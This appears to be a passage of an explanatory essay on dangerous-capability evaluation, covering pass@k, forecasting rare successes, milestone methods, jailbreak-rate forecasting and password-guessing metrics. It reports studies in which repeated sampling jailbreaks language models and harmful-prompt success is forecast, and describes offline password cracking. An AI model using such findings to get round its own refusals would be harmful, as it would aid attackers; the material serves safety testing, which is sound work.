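Reporting several figures is often useful, since the reader may have a different user in mind. *CliffCompaction* (2026), a study of coding agents, reports the single-attempt rate, the pass@k and the rate achieved by a practical selector. For a dangerous capability, the gap between the last two shows how much more harm a better verifier could make possible without any change to the model.

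### What a failed attempt costs

Failed attempts in the real world, unlike those in a test, can have lasting effects. An intruder may set off an alarm or lose access to a stolen account. A chemist may use up materials that are hard to replace, or injure himself.

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, and that after each failure there is a probability q that something stops the attacker for good. An attempt can end the search by succeeding, with probability p, or by failing and getting him stopped, with probability (1 − p)q. Otherwise he tries again. His chance of ever succeeding is therefore

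p / (p + (1 − p)q)

This is the formula for a verifier that accepts every right answer, with q in place of f, because a failure that gets the attacker stopped ends the search just as a wrongly accepted answer does. If he makes at most k attempts, the result has to be multiplied by 1 − ((1 − p)(1 − q))<sup>k</sup>. For the task with a 2% success rate, this gives:

| Chance of being stopped after each failure | Average number of attempts before the search ends | Success within 100 attempts | Success with no limit on attempts |
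|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 87% | 100% |
| 1% | 34 | 64% | 67% |
| 10% | 8.5 | 17% | 17% |
| 50% | 2 | 4% | 4% |

With a 10% chance of being stopped, the attacker has a 16% chance of success within 25 attempts, and thousands more attempts would add less than one percentage point. A pass@100 of 87% therefore greatly overstates what he can do. But this limit applies to each attacker separately. If ten attackers try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 84%, unless the defender learns from the first failed attack and repairs the flaw.

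Being stopped may also mean prison or injury, which can make even the first attempt not worth the risk. If the attacker gains V from success and loses L when stopped, an attempt is worth making only if pV is greater than (1 − p)qL. With a 2% chance of success and a 10% chance of being stopped after a failure, V has to be more than 4.9 times L. If p and q never changed, he would either not start or keep going until he succeeded or was stopped. In practice, repeated failure suggests that the task is harder than he thought, as with the hard programming tasks in Stroebl and colleagues' study, so at some point he should give up.

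A shortage of materials puts a fixed limit on k. Someone with enough for three attempts at the 2% task has about a 6% chance of success, however likely the model would be to succeed in a hundred attempts.

An attacker can avoid much of this risk by checking his attempts in private first. (Password researchers make a similar distinction between online and offline guessing.) Suppose he has a rough copy of the target that accepts every working exploit and 5% of the others. If 2% of his exploits work, 29% of those the copy accepts will work on the real target. If he tries only those, and still faces a 10% chance of being stopped after each failure, his overall chance of success rises from 17% to 80%. To estimate the danger, a tester therefore needs to know how accurate a copy the attacker could build and how many attempts he could make.

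## How success grows with attempts, and how to predict it from few

A developer might run each dangerous task ten times before releasing a model, while users could make millions of attempts afterwards. To estimate what those users could achieve, testers have to extend the pass@k curve far beyond the number of attempts they have made. The estimate's accuracy depends mostly on the hardest tasks, which testers learn least about from a few attempts.

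### Ten thousand attempts per problem

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how success grows with the number of attempts. They made 10,000 attempts at each problem in four benchmarks: school maths (GSM8K), harder maths (MATH), formal proofs (MiniF2F) and competitive programming (CodeContests). On a fifth benchmark, SWE-bench Lite, where an agent repairs real software, they made only 250 attempts per problem to limit the cost.

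| Model and benchmark | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) |
| Gemma-2B on CodeContests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 attempts) |
| Pythia-160M on MATH | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 attempts) |

These models are now far out of date. At the time, the best system on SWE-bench Lite solved 43% of the problems with one attempt, so a much weaker model beat it just by making more attempts. More attempts didn't always help, since none of the eight Pythia models solved any CodeContests problem in 10,000 attempts.

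The Pythia result on MATH also needs careful interpretation, because only the final answer had to be right. Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 correct answers to GSM8K problems and found more than 90% of it sound. But those answers came from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a much larger model. The Pythia model was right only once in 370 attempts, so it may well have been guessing.

They fitted most of the curves with the formula

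log c ≈ ak<sup>b</sup>

where c is the share of problems solved within k attempts, and a and b are negative constants that differ between models and benchmarks. The fit was loose in places, most obviously for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MiniF2F. They also noticed that models from the same family had curves of nearly the same shape, shifted sideways. If one model needed ten times as many attempts to get from 20% to 40%, its relatives did too. A full curve for an older model can therefore give a rough first guess for its successor, though a new training method might change the shape.

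### Why the average improves so slowly

Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 82.9% of the MATH problems within 100 attempts. If all the problems had been equally hard, 200 attempts would have left only 3% of them unsolved. In fact, two of the 128 problems (1.6%) were still unsolved after 10,000 attempts.

On a single task, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially, since each new attempt multiplies it by 1 − p. The average over many tasks often follows a power law instead, in which ten times as many attempts divide the unsolved share by a constant factor. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained how both can be true. Once the easy tasks are out of the way, the average depends on harder ones, whose failure rates fall more slowly. Three tasks are enough to show the effect:

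| Attempts | Chance that all fail, p = 10% | Chance that all fail, p = 1% | Chance that all fail, p = 0.1% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% | 96% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 99% | 75% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% | 90% | 42% |
| 1,000 | almost 0% | 0.004% | 37% | 12% |
| 10,000 | almost 0% | almost 0% | 0.005% | 0.002% |

The average falls gradually as long as there are harder tasks left to dominate it, and sharply once there are none. The gradual decline can last much longer on a large benchmark with many tasks whose success rates are close to zero.

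To get the power law itself, let f(p) be the density of tasks whose success probability is p. The share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts is

∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> (1 − p)<sup>k</sup> f(p) dp

Suppose that f(p) is close to Cp<sup>b−1</sup> when p is small, where C and b are positive constants (this b is the one in Brown and colleagues' formula with its sign reversed). When k is large, (1 − p)<sup>k</sup> is practically zero except for very small p, and there it is close to e<sup>−kp</sup>. The integral is then approximately

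C ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>∞</sup> e<sup>−kp</sup> p<sup>b−1</sup> dp = C Γ(b) k<sup>−b</sup>

Γ(b) doesn't depend on k, so the unsolved share falls as k<sup>−b</sup>. When this share is small, it nearly equals −log c, which gives the curve that Brown and colleagues fitted. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse, that under mild conditions a power law in the average implies a density of this form near zero.

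Informally, k attempts will probably solve a task if p is well above 1/k and probably won't if p is well below it. The unsolved share is therefore roughly the share of tasks with p below 1/k. If b is 1, the density of p is flat near zero, so making ten times as many attempts cuts the number of unsolved tasks to a tenth. The same increase only halves that number if b is 0.3, because more of the tasks then have p close to zero.

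Schaeffer and colleagues tested the explanation on Pythia models' answers to 128 MATH problems and on repeated attempts to jailbreak several leading models (get them to comply with requests they are trained to refuse). The failure rate fell exponentially with repeated attempts on each problem and each of 159 harmful prompts, and the average failure rate followed a power law for most models. The exception was Llama 3 8B, whose average fell faster than any power law. Every prompt had jailbroken that model within the budget, so there were no very hard prompts to slow the average's decline.

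### Fitting the spread of difficulty instead of the curve

Kazdan and colleagues list four faults in the obvious forecasting method, which is to calculate pass@k for small k, plot the results on logarithmic scales and extend a straight line. The estimates for different values of k come from the same attempts, so they aren't independent evidence. They also differ in precision, which ordinary regression doesn't account for. Some sets of tasks don't follow a power law at all. Where a power law does hold, it may start only at values of k that require more attempts than the tester can make.

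The last fault can be serious. Suppose that the unsolved share after k attempts is 0.9/k + 0.1/k<sup>0.1</sup>. The first term dominates at the start but shrinks much faster than the second. After ten attempts, 17% of the tasks are unsolved, and a straight line on log-log axes through the first and tenth attempts predicts that 0.08% will be unsolved after 10,000. The true figure is 4%, about fifty times as high.

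Kazdan and colleagues fit the spread of difficulty among the tasks instead. They assume that the success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The number of successes on each task then follows what statisticians call a beta-binomial distribution. They find the α and β that make the observed numbers of successes most likely, and use them to calculate pass@k for any k. The predicted share of unsolved tasks is

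β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + k − 1)/(α + β + k − 1)

Each factor is the chance that the next attempt at a task fails, given that all earlier attempts failed. The factors gradually rise towards 1 because the more attempts at a task have failed, the harder it probably is. For large k the product falls as k<sup>−α</sup>, so α takes the place of b in the power law.

With α = 0.2 and β = 1.8, for example, the average success rate for one attempt is 10%. The predicted pass@k is 34% for ten attempts, 57% for a hundred, 73% for a thousand and 83% for ten thousand. Under the same fit, a model that has failed a task in all ten attempts still has a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 1,000, provided that the task is typical of the set.

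They also change how attempts are divided among tasks. Each new attempt goes to the task with the fewest successes so far, and ties go to the task with the fewest attempts. An easy task therefore gets no more attempts after its first success until the others catch up. They support this with a calculation for a simpler estimator of pass@k, where the ideal number of attempts at a task is proportional to √(p(1 − p)<sup>2k−1</sup>) and p is the chance that one attempt succeeds. This is largest when p = 1/(2k), so the most informative tasks for predicting pass@100 are those the model solves about once in 200 attempts. A tester doesn't know p in advance, so favouring tasks with few successes is a practical substitute.

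They tested the method on existing records of 10,000 attempts per task for maths problems, programming problems and harmful requests. Each forecast used between 10 and 10,000 attempts in total, spread over all the tasks. They compared the forecasts with the full record for values of k up to 10,000. The straight-line method often predicted success rates above 100%. An earlier method by Schaeffer and colleagues, which sorted tasks into bins by success rate and fitted a distribution to the bins, did better, but its forecasts were consistently too low for large k. For some models, the new method's mean squared error was less than a tenth of the other methods', so its typical error was about a third as large.

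The results provide weaker evidence on how to distribute the attempts, because Kazdan and colleagues could not isolate that effect in the real data. In simulations, the gain was largest when there were a few very hard tasks and many easy ones. It was small when most tasks were hard, as they often are in tests of dangerous capabilities, because few tasks drop out and free up attempts.

Impossible tasks can also distort forecasts. In one simulation, half the tasks had a 30% chance of success on each attempt and the other half had none, so pass@k could not exceed 50%. Spreading attempts evenly across tasks gave forecasts that were too high, because a task that fails a few times could be either impossible or just hard. Concentrating attempts on the failing tasks quickly corrected the error. But a beta distribution gives no task a success probability of exactly zero, so even a good fit implies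 that pass@k approaches 100% as k grows.

### What a row of failures rules out

If no attempt at a task has succeeded, a tester can still put an upper limit on p. The usual 95% limit is the success probability at which n failures in a row would happen 5% of the time:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>

For ten failures, this gives 26%. For larger n it is close to 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three.

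Ten failures therefore say very little about an attacker who can make many attempts. A task with a success probability of 0.5% shows no success in ten attempts 95% of the time, yet a thousand attempts succeed at least once 99% of the time. The table turns the limit on p into a limit on what an attacker could achieve:

| Failures in a row | Limit on success per attempt | Limit on success within 100 attempts | Limit on success within 1,000 attempts |
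|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 100 | 3% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3% | 26% |

If the attacker makes K attempts, the limit is 1 − 0.05<sup>K/n</sup>. A tester who makes as many attempts as the attacker and fails every time can say only that the attacker's chance of success is below 95%. To lower that limit to 5%, the tester needs about 58 times as many attempts as the attacker, all of them failures. For an attacker with a thousand attempts, that means 58,000 failures, which is impractical for any task that takes an agent hours.

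Testing more tasks doesn't solve this problem. A thousand failures, ten on each of a hundred tasks, put an upper bound of about 0.3% on the average success rate across those tasks. But any one of the tasks, possibly the dangerous one, could still have a success rate of 26%.

### Splitting a task into milestones

Since direct testing of rare successes is so expensive, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two indirect methods in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). The milestone method divides a task into steps that the agent has to complete in order. Testers start the agent at each step, as if it had completed the earlier ones, and multiply the success rates:

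P(task) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given step 2) × …

If a task has three steps and the agent has a 10% chance of completing each one, it completes the whole task once in a thousand attempts on average. A tester would need thousands of full attempts to measure that rate, but a hundred runs at each step would produce about ten successes per step.

In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) compared these estimates with the results of 100 full attempts at each of ten tasks, using GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. The true success rate lay within the method's 97.5% interval on nine tasks when a full attempt counted as successful only if the agent had submitted every intermediate answer correctly and in order. When any attempt with the right final answer counted as successful, the true rate lay outside the interval on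 seven tasks, and the method's estimates were too low.

| Task | Full attempts with the right final answer | Milestone estimate | Expert best-of-N estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modify and run a program, twice | 3% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Follow puzzles through a set of folders | 79% | 39% | 0.4% |
| Calculate volumes of freon | 91% | 56% | 0.2% |
| Keep doubling a number | 96% | 95% | 0.4% |

The milestone estimates are low because the agent can reach the goal by a route the testers didn't plan, for instance by doing the steps in another order or skipping one. Højmark and colleagues deliberately chose tasks with a natural sequence, so the error could be worse on open-ended tasks. Only one of their tasks, the program task, had a very low success rate, and the estimate there was about thirty times too low. One task is weak evidence about rare successes in general, but underestimating them is the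 more dangerous error.

Even if the milestones are right, the risk depends on how much progress an attacker loses when a step fails. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) reanalysed a four-milestone task from Phuong and colleagues' paper, on which two early Gemini models had failed all ten runs at every milestone. They calculated how many tries at single milestones an attacker could make before they could no longer be 97.5% confident that his chance of finishing the task was at most 1%. The limit is 185 tries if every failure sends him back to the beginning, but only 10 if he keeps the milestones he has passed.

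The difference is so large because an attacker who loses his progress after a failure needs four successes in a row, while one who keeps it needs only four in total. The forty failures are compatible with a success rate of 8.8% at each milestone. At that rate, 100 tries would finish the task about 0.5% of the time if he has to start again after each failure, and about 98% of the time if he doesn't. An intruder who saves a copy of the machine after each step keeps his progress. Both limits also depend on three assumptions that the test doesn't check: that the prepared starting points are no harder than the situations an agent gets itself into, that there is no other route to the goal, and that the agent doesn't improve as it goes along.

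### Measuring how much help the agent needs

Phuong and colleagues' other method, expert best-of-N, is for tasks on which the agent gets stuck even with milestones. At every step, the model produces N possible actions, and software ranks them by the probability the model assigns to each. An expert goes down the list and picks the first one that seems to make progress. The further down the list that action is, the more the expert has helped the model, so the more the estimated chance of success is reduced. Picking the action in position i multiplies the estimate by 1/(i(i + 1)), which is 1/2 for the first position, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third.

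The penalty halves the estimate even when the agent's first choice is correct. In Højmark and colleagues' doubling task, the agent almost never failed, but the estimate was 0.4%, which is what eight correct first choices would give (1/256). All ten estimates were too low and had little relation to the true success rates. A different penalty wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a tester could always add trivial steps to an easy task until its estimate matched that of a hard one.

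The correct adjustment would require comparing how likely the model is to take an action by itself and under the expert's guidance. Højmark and colleagues recommend looking for better methods among those that physicists and engineers use to simulate rare events. In the meantime, expert best-of-N can still show that a model is capable of each step with some help, and a high estimate from the milestone method can serve as a warning, but a low estimate from either method is a poor reason to call a model safe.

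### Forecasting from the most effective prompts

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) examines how the danger grows with the number of different prompts users send a model after its release. A prompt that the model nearly always refuses may still produce a harmful answer once in a million times, and much of the danger often comes from the few most effective prompts. The paper therefore uses a small sample of prompts to forecast how well the best of a much larger number, n, will work.

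Jones and colleagues measure the probability p that each test prompt produces the harmful output, and convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that for a broad class of distributions, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises, among the highest scores. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to the score that only one prompt in n would exceed.

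Every tenfold increase in n multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose that the best prompt in 100 works once in 10<sup>6</sup> tries and the best in 1,000 works once in 10<sup>4</sup>. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase, the best prompt in 10,000 will work about once in 460 tries, and the best in 100,000 about once in 60.

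The test of the method used 100,000 generated prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts were used to predict how effective the best prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 would be. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some of the misses must have been huge. The method underestimated the danger in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a log-normal distribution to all the prompts.

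Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out all other ways of giving the same information. A smaller experiment sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a word that indicated harmful information. Its average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, although the probabilities were higher than in the other tests. Across all the experiments, the forecasts extended at most three orders of magnitude beyond the sample. They also assumed that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, which does not hold if an attacker learns from refusals.

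### When to refuse a forecast

Every method here fills in the part of the tail that the tester hasn't seen with an assumption:

| Method | What it assumes about the unseen part |
|---|---|
| Limit from zero successes | Nothing about other tasks, only that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed |
| Straight line on logarithmic scales | The power law has already begun |
| Beta-binomial fit | Success rates follow a beta distribution, and no task is impossible |
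| Milestones | There is one route to the goal, and prepared starting points are realistic |
| Expert best-of-N | A fixed penalty for each choice reflects the model's real chance of making it |
| Extreme-value fit | The ten best test prompts are already in the tail, and later prompts come from the same source |

A forecast is useless if there are no successes to fit. When every attempt at every task has failed, the most likely beta distribution has all its weight at zero, and the predicted pass@k is 0% even for a million attempts. The tester should then report the upper limit and the number of attempts. They should do the same when there are only one or two successes, because a single lucky run could change the whole curve.

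With more successes, she can check the model against her own data by fitting it to the first ten attempts at each task and predicting the result of the first hundred. If the prediction is far off, she has no reason to trust the model's forecast for ten thousand. It also helps to fit a second distribution with a different shape near zero. If the two fits agree on all the observed attempts but predict 20% and 80% success at the attacker's budget, the forecast is determined by the choice of distribution, not the data.

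She should also check that the rare successes aren't verifier errors, since even a few would inflate the forecast. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results for the same program.

Finally, a forecast for a set of tasks may not apply to the one that matters. In the beta-binomial example above, a task with ten failures had a 59% chance of being solved within the next thousand attempts, assuming it resembled the other tasks. If a tester is worried about a particular attack that is harder than anything else in the set, or that needs a skill the other tasks don't, she can rely only on the attempts at that attack. Ten failures are too few to show whether it would succeed within a thousand more.

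## How password researchers measure guessing

Password researchers have measured how success depends on the number of attempts for much longer than AI testers have, and some of their methods carry over to AI models. They have the same trouble measuring the tail, because every cracking program eventually has to stop with many passwords still unbroken.

Password researchers have a simpler problem in one respect, because the attacker has an almost perfect verifier. A careful website stores only a hash of each password, a scrambled string that is easy to compute from the password but practically impossible to reverse. When someone logs in, the site hashes what they typed and compares the result with the stored hash. Bonneau (2012), in *Guessing human-chosen secrets*, distinguishes online attacks, where the attacker submits guesses to the site itself, from offline attacks, where he has stolen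 the hashes and tests guesses on his own computers. The site can limit the number of online guesses, but only the attacker's computing power limits offline guesses.

### Thirty years of results that didn't fit together

In 1979, Morris and Thompson recovered 84% of some 3,000 passwords by trying dictionary words and all strings of six characters. Dozens of cracking studies followed. Bonneau tried to plot their results on one graph in *The science of guessing* (2012), but found them very hard to compare because each study had used a different number of guesses, and some reported only how long the software had run.

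Few of the studies could be repeated. Most of the recent ones used John the Ripper, a cracking program that had gone through 21 versions since 2001 and came with 20 word lists and many settings. Others used software that was not public.

The results also depended on who ran the attack. In 2006, Bruce Schneier analysed about 50,000 passwords that criminals had phished from MySpace users. Three years later, another team attacked the same passwords about a hundred times more efficiently, just by choosing a better word list. A low success rate could therefore mean that the passwords were strong or that the tester had picked the wrong list.

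Some researchers estimated a password's strength from its length and the types of character in it, without trying to crack it, and called the result entropy. Bonneau objects that these estimates rest on many assumptions about how people choose passwords, and that they have predicted actual cracking poorly.

### Why entropy and averages mislead

Even a correct entropy figure would be the wrong measure. If the passwords on a site have probabilities p<sub>1</sub>, p<sub>2</sub> and so on, their Shannon entropy is

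H = −Σ p<sub>i</sub> log<sub>2</sub> p<sub>i</sub>

Shannon entropy is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify a user's password, if each question can be about any group of passwords ("Is it one of these thousand?"). But an attacker can ask about only one password at a time. Suppose that half of a site's users choose "123456" and the other half choose random 128-bit strings. The entropy is a secure-sounding 65 bits, but a single guess opens half of the accounts.

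A more natural measure is the average number of guesses an attacker needs if he tries the most common password first, then the next most common, and so on:

G = Σ i·p<sub>i</sub>

A few users can distort this average. In 2009, hackers leaked 32 million passwords from RockYou, a gaming website. Just over twenty users seem to have chosen random 128-bit strings, each of which would take about 2<sup>127</sup> guesses to find. They make up more than one in every 2<sup>21</sup> users, so they alone raise the average to at least 2<sup>106</sup> guesses, or about 10<sup>32</sup>. Yet trying "123456" once on every account would have opened nearly 1% of them.

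A real attacker would break into the accounts with easily guessed passwords and give up on the rest, including those protected by random strings. A useful measure therefore has to include the point at which the attacker gives up.

### Measures for an attacker who gives up

Bonneau assumes an ideal attacker who knows exactly how common each password is and guesses the most common first, so the results don't depend on anyone's software or word list. He uses three measures, which we can illustrate with a site where users choose among only six passwords, with probabilities 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1.

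The β-success-rate is the share of accounts that fall if the attacker makes at most β guesses at each:

λ<sub>β</sub> = p<sub>1</sub> + p<sub>2</sub> + … + p<sub>β</sub>

Here one guess breaks 40% of the accounts and two guesses break 60%.

The α-work-factor, μ<sub>α</sub>, is the smallest number of guesses per account that breaks at least a share α of the accounts. To break half of the accounts, the attacker needs two guesses per account, because one would break only 40%.

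Both measures ignore the guesses he saves by moving on as soon as an account opens. Bonneau's own measure, α-guesswork, counts the guesses he actually makes per account, on average. Writing μ for μ<sub>α</sub> and λ for the share of accounts that μ guesses break, it is

G<sub>α</sub> = (1 − λ)·μ + Σ<sub>i≤μ</sub> i·p<sub>i</sub>

The first term covers the accounts the attacker fails to break, on each of which he uses all μ guesses. The sum covers the accounts he breaks. For half of the accounts in the example, this gives 0.4 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.6 guesses.

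If α is 1, the attacker never gives up and the measure becomes the ordinary average, which is 2.6 here. If one user in a million then switches to a random 128-bit string, the ordinary average rises to about 10<sup>32</sup>, while the figure for half of the accounts stays at 1.6.

To make the measures comparable, Bonneau converts them into bits. He asks how many equally likely passwords a site would need to have for the attacker to do equally well there, and takes the base-2 logarithm of that number. With N equally likely passwords, β guesses break β/N of the accounts, so the equivalent N is β/λ<sub>β</sub>. One guess in the example is equivalent to 1/0.4 = 2.5 passwords, or 1.32 bits. The work factor converts in the same way, with N = μ/λ. For α-guesswork, the equivalent number is

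N = (2G<sub>α</sub>/λ − 1) / (2 − λ)

For half of the accounts, that is about 3.1 passwords, or 1.63 bits. The table gives the other values, using the work factor for the last two columns:

| Guesses allowed per account | Accounts broken | Average guesses made per account | Equivalent number of equally likely passwords | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.32 |
| 2 | 60% | 1.6 | 3.3 | 1.74 |
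| 3 | 70% | 2.0 | 4.3 | 2.10 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.3 | 5.0 | 2.32 |
| 5 | 90% | 2.5 | 5.6 | 2.47 |
| 6 | 100% | 2.6 | 6.0 | 2.58 |

Plotting the bits against the share of accounts broken gives the site's guessing curve. If all passwords were equally likely, it would be a flat line, because an attacker would gain nothing by settling for fewer accounts. In the example it climbs from 1.32 to 2.58 bits, and for real passwords it climbs much further. (Many researchers swap the axes and plot the share broken against the number of guesses.)

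No single point on the curve can represent all of it. Bonneau shows that for any two success rates, there is a set of passwords for which the difficulty of reaching them differs by arbitrarily many bits. *The science of password guessing* (2012), his summary on the security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, explains that different values of α represent different attackers, from an opportunist who tries a few guesses on many accounts to someone running a long offline search.

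### Nearly 70 million Yahoo users

Bonneau then measured the curve for 69.3 million Yahoo users. For 48 hours in May 2011, a server placed in front of some of the company's login machines combined each password with a secret random key and hashed the result. The key had to be destroyed before the analysis began. Bonneau could therefore see how many users shared each password without learning any of the passwords.

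The most common password was used on 1.08% of the accounts, which is equivalent to 6.5 bits of security. Ten guesses per account would break nearly 2% of the accounts, equivalent to 9.1 bits. For an attacker who wants to break half of the accounts, α-guesswork is 21.6 bits, equivalent to about three million equally likely passwords. Bonneau's rule of thumb is that passwords provide fewer than 10 bits of security against online guessing on many accounts and about 20 bits against an offline attack.

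Bonneau also compared groups of users by age, language, account history and other characteristics, and found no group whose passwords were generally strong. Users who had stored a payment card with Yahoo chose the most obvious passwords less often, but did no better than average against an offline attack. The attacker's choice of word list mattered less than one might expect. Guessing the 1,000 most common passwords among French speakers broke 10% of French speakers' accounts. Using the list for Vietnamese speakers, the worst match he found, still broke 2.1% of them.

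The upper part of the curve is less certain. In the sample, 42.5% of users had a password that nobody else had, so the data can't show how rare those passwords are. Bonneau therefore fitted a distribution to the password frequencies, much as Kazdan and colleagues fitted one to the difficulty of tasks. His estimate for half of the accounts changed by less than one bit when he used only 500,000 users. But this stability doesn't prove that the fitted distribution is right, and a statistical test firmly rejected it. The ten-guess figure is more reliable because it depends only on common passwords, which he could count directly.

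### Guess numbers

Modeling an ideal attacker doesn't tell a user whether her own password is strong. The model also may not resemble real attackers, who don't know exactly how common each password is. Other researchers therefore kept simulating real cracking methods but reported the results in a standard form. A password's guess number is how many guesses a particular method, trained on particular data, makes before reaching that password. The guess cutoff is the point at which the testers stop counting.

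Kelley, Komanduri and colleagues, in *Guess again (and again and again)* (2012), found a way to calculate many guess numbers without making the guesses. Suppose a program tries all three-letter strings from a three-letter alphabet in a fixed order. If it tries the password's first letter second, it must first try nine strings that begin with the wrong letter. If it then tries the correct second letter first and the correct third letter last, it makes two more wrong guesses, so the password's guess number is 12. A similar calculation works for a more efficient method that learns common password structures, although its lookup tables took up as much as 1.3 terabytes each. The researchers set that method's cutoff at 50 trillion guesses.

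They applied this to 12,000 passwords that paid volunteers had created under different rules. Their most comprehensive experiment, which trained the method on public word lists and some of the volunteers' passwords, gave these results:

| Rule | Cracked within a billion guesses | Cracked when the method ran out of guesses |
|---|---|---|
| At least 8 characters | 40.3% | 63.0% |
| At least 8 characters, and not on a list of 5 billion likely guesses | 2.9% | 31.0% |
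| At least 8 characters of all four types, with no dictionary word | 1.4% | 26.4% |
| At least 16 characters | 9.5% | 14.6% |

The 16-character rule is worse than the two stricter 8-character rules against an attacker who makes a billion guesses, but better than both against one who can make many more. Because the curves cross, calling one rule stronger makes sense only for a given number of guesses.

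Training data mattered most for the hard passwords. Adding a large commercial word list and a sample of the volunteers' passwords to the training data nearly doubled the share cracked under the three strictest rules but made much less difference under the others.

### Four programs against hired professionals

Guess numbers standardise reporting, but they still depend on the guessing method and how well the tester configures it. Ur, Segreti and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Real-World Accuracies and Biases in Modeling Password Guessability*, tested how much this matters by comparing four automated methods with KoreLogic, a password-recovery company.

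The researchers used 13,345 passwords from earlier research, created under four sets of rules. Two of the automated methods, John the Ripper and Hashcat, start from a word list and alter the words with "mangling rules", such as adding digits or replacing letters with symbols. The third method learns common structures, such as six letters followed by two digits, and fills them with common strings. The fourth is a Markov model, which predicts each character from the five before it. All four used the same training data, and some made up to 100 trillion (10<sup>14</sup>) guesses.

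On passwords that had to contain all four types of character, Hashcat cracked about 2% with its default rules and 30% with rules written by an expert user. John the Ripper went from under 3% to 29%. Many published studies had used default settings, which made passwords look much safer than they were.

KoreLogic cracked 44% of the same set within 10<sup>14</sup> guesses, and 33% of each of two sets of longer passwords. It was slower at the start, and on passwords of at least 12 characters with at least three character types, all four automated methods were ahead of its professionals until past 10<sup>13</sup> guesses. An analyst then looked at the passwords cracked so far and wrote new rules, and the success rate rose sharply. In a separate trial, the company's private mangling rules helped much more than its private word lists.

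No single automated method matched the professionals, so Ur and colleagues gave each password the lowest guess number that any of the four methods achieved. Up to about 10<sup>13</sup> guesses, the professionals never did much better than this minimum and often did worse, so the researchers recommend it as a cautious stand-in for an expert. The minimum involves some hindsight, because an attacker wouldn't know beforehand which method would guess a given password first. Running all four side by side would take up to four times as many guesses, which is a small factor when guess numbers range over many powers of ten.

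The choice of method matters much less for a whole set of passwords than for a single one. Well-configured methods ranked the four sets similarly. But among passwords that John the Ripper or the structure-based method cracked, 51% had guess numbers that differed by more than a factor of ten between the two. John the Ripper guessed "P@ssw0rd!" on its 801st attempt. The structure-based method never guessed it, because it handles letters, digits and symbols as separate pieces rather than as one word. However, it guessed "Abc@1993" on its 48,670th attempt, while John the Ripper never did.

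Guess numbers also don't account for the time and hardware each guess takes. In three days, Hashcat made 10<sup>15</sup> guesses on a graphics card worth about $500, while the Markov model made 10<sup>10</sup> on a server worth about $10,000. The Markov model's guesses were better, but Hashcat made 100,000 times as many, so it cracks more passwords in the same time when the site's hash function is fast. When hashing is slow enough to take up most of the attacker's time, methods that choose their guesses more carefully have the advantage.

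### Passwords beyond the cutoff

If a method hasn't reached a password by a cutoff of 10<sup>12</sup> guesses, the tester knows only that the password's guess number is higher than that. It could be 10<sup>13</sup> or 10<sup>40</sup>. Statisticians call such a result censored. Leaving these passwords out of an average makes the whole set look far too weak, because only the easy ones remain. Entering the cutoff as their guess number also makes the set look too weak, though less so. When Ur and colleagues compared two methods, they recorded uncracked passwords as one guess past the cutoff and noted that the differences they found were therefore minimum values.

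Survival analysis was designed for this kind of data. Medical researchers use it when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. Suppose a tester has 100 passwords and makes 1,000 guesses on a random half of them and a million on each of the others. The first 1,000 guesses crack ten passwords in each half. She continues with the 40 left in the second half and cracks ten more. A simple count gives 30 cracked out of 100, which is too low for a million guesses because she stopped at 1,000 on half of the passwords. Survival analysis instead multiplies the share of passwords that survived the first 1,000 guesses (80%) by the share of the remaining 40 that survived the rest (75%), which gives 60%. It therefore estimates that a million guesses would crack 40%.

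The calculation is valid only if the decision to stop didn't depend on how hard the passwords were. A tester who gave up early on the ones that looked hopeless would get an estimate that was too high. The calculation also can't show what happens after the longest search. Mazurek, Komanduri and colleagues used survival analysis on passwords from Carnegie Mellon University in *Measuring Password Guessability for an Entire University* (2013), which let them compare groups of users even though many of the passwords had no known guess number.

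Researchers can estimate guess numbers far beyond any practical cutoff for some cracking methods. In *Monte Carlo Strength Evaluation* (2015), Dell'Amico and Filippone do this for methods that give every possible password a probability and guess the most probable first. A password's guess number then depends on how many passwords have a higher probability. Listing them all could take centuries, so Dell'Amico and Filippone estimate how many there are from a random sample.

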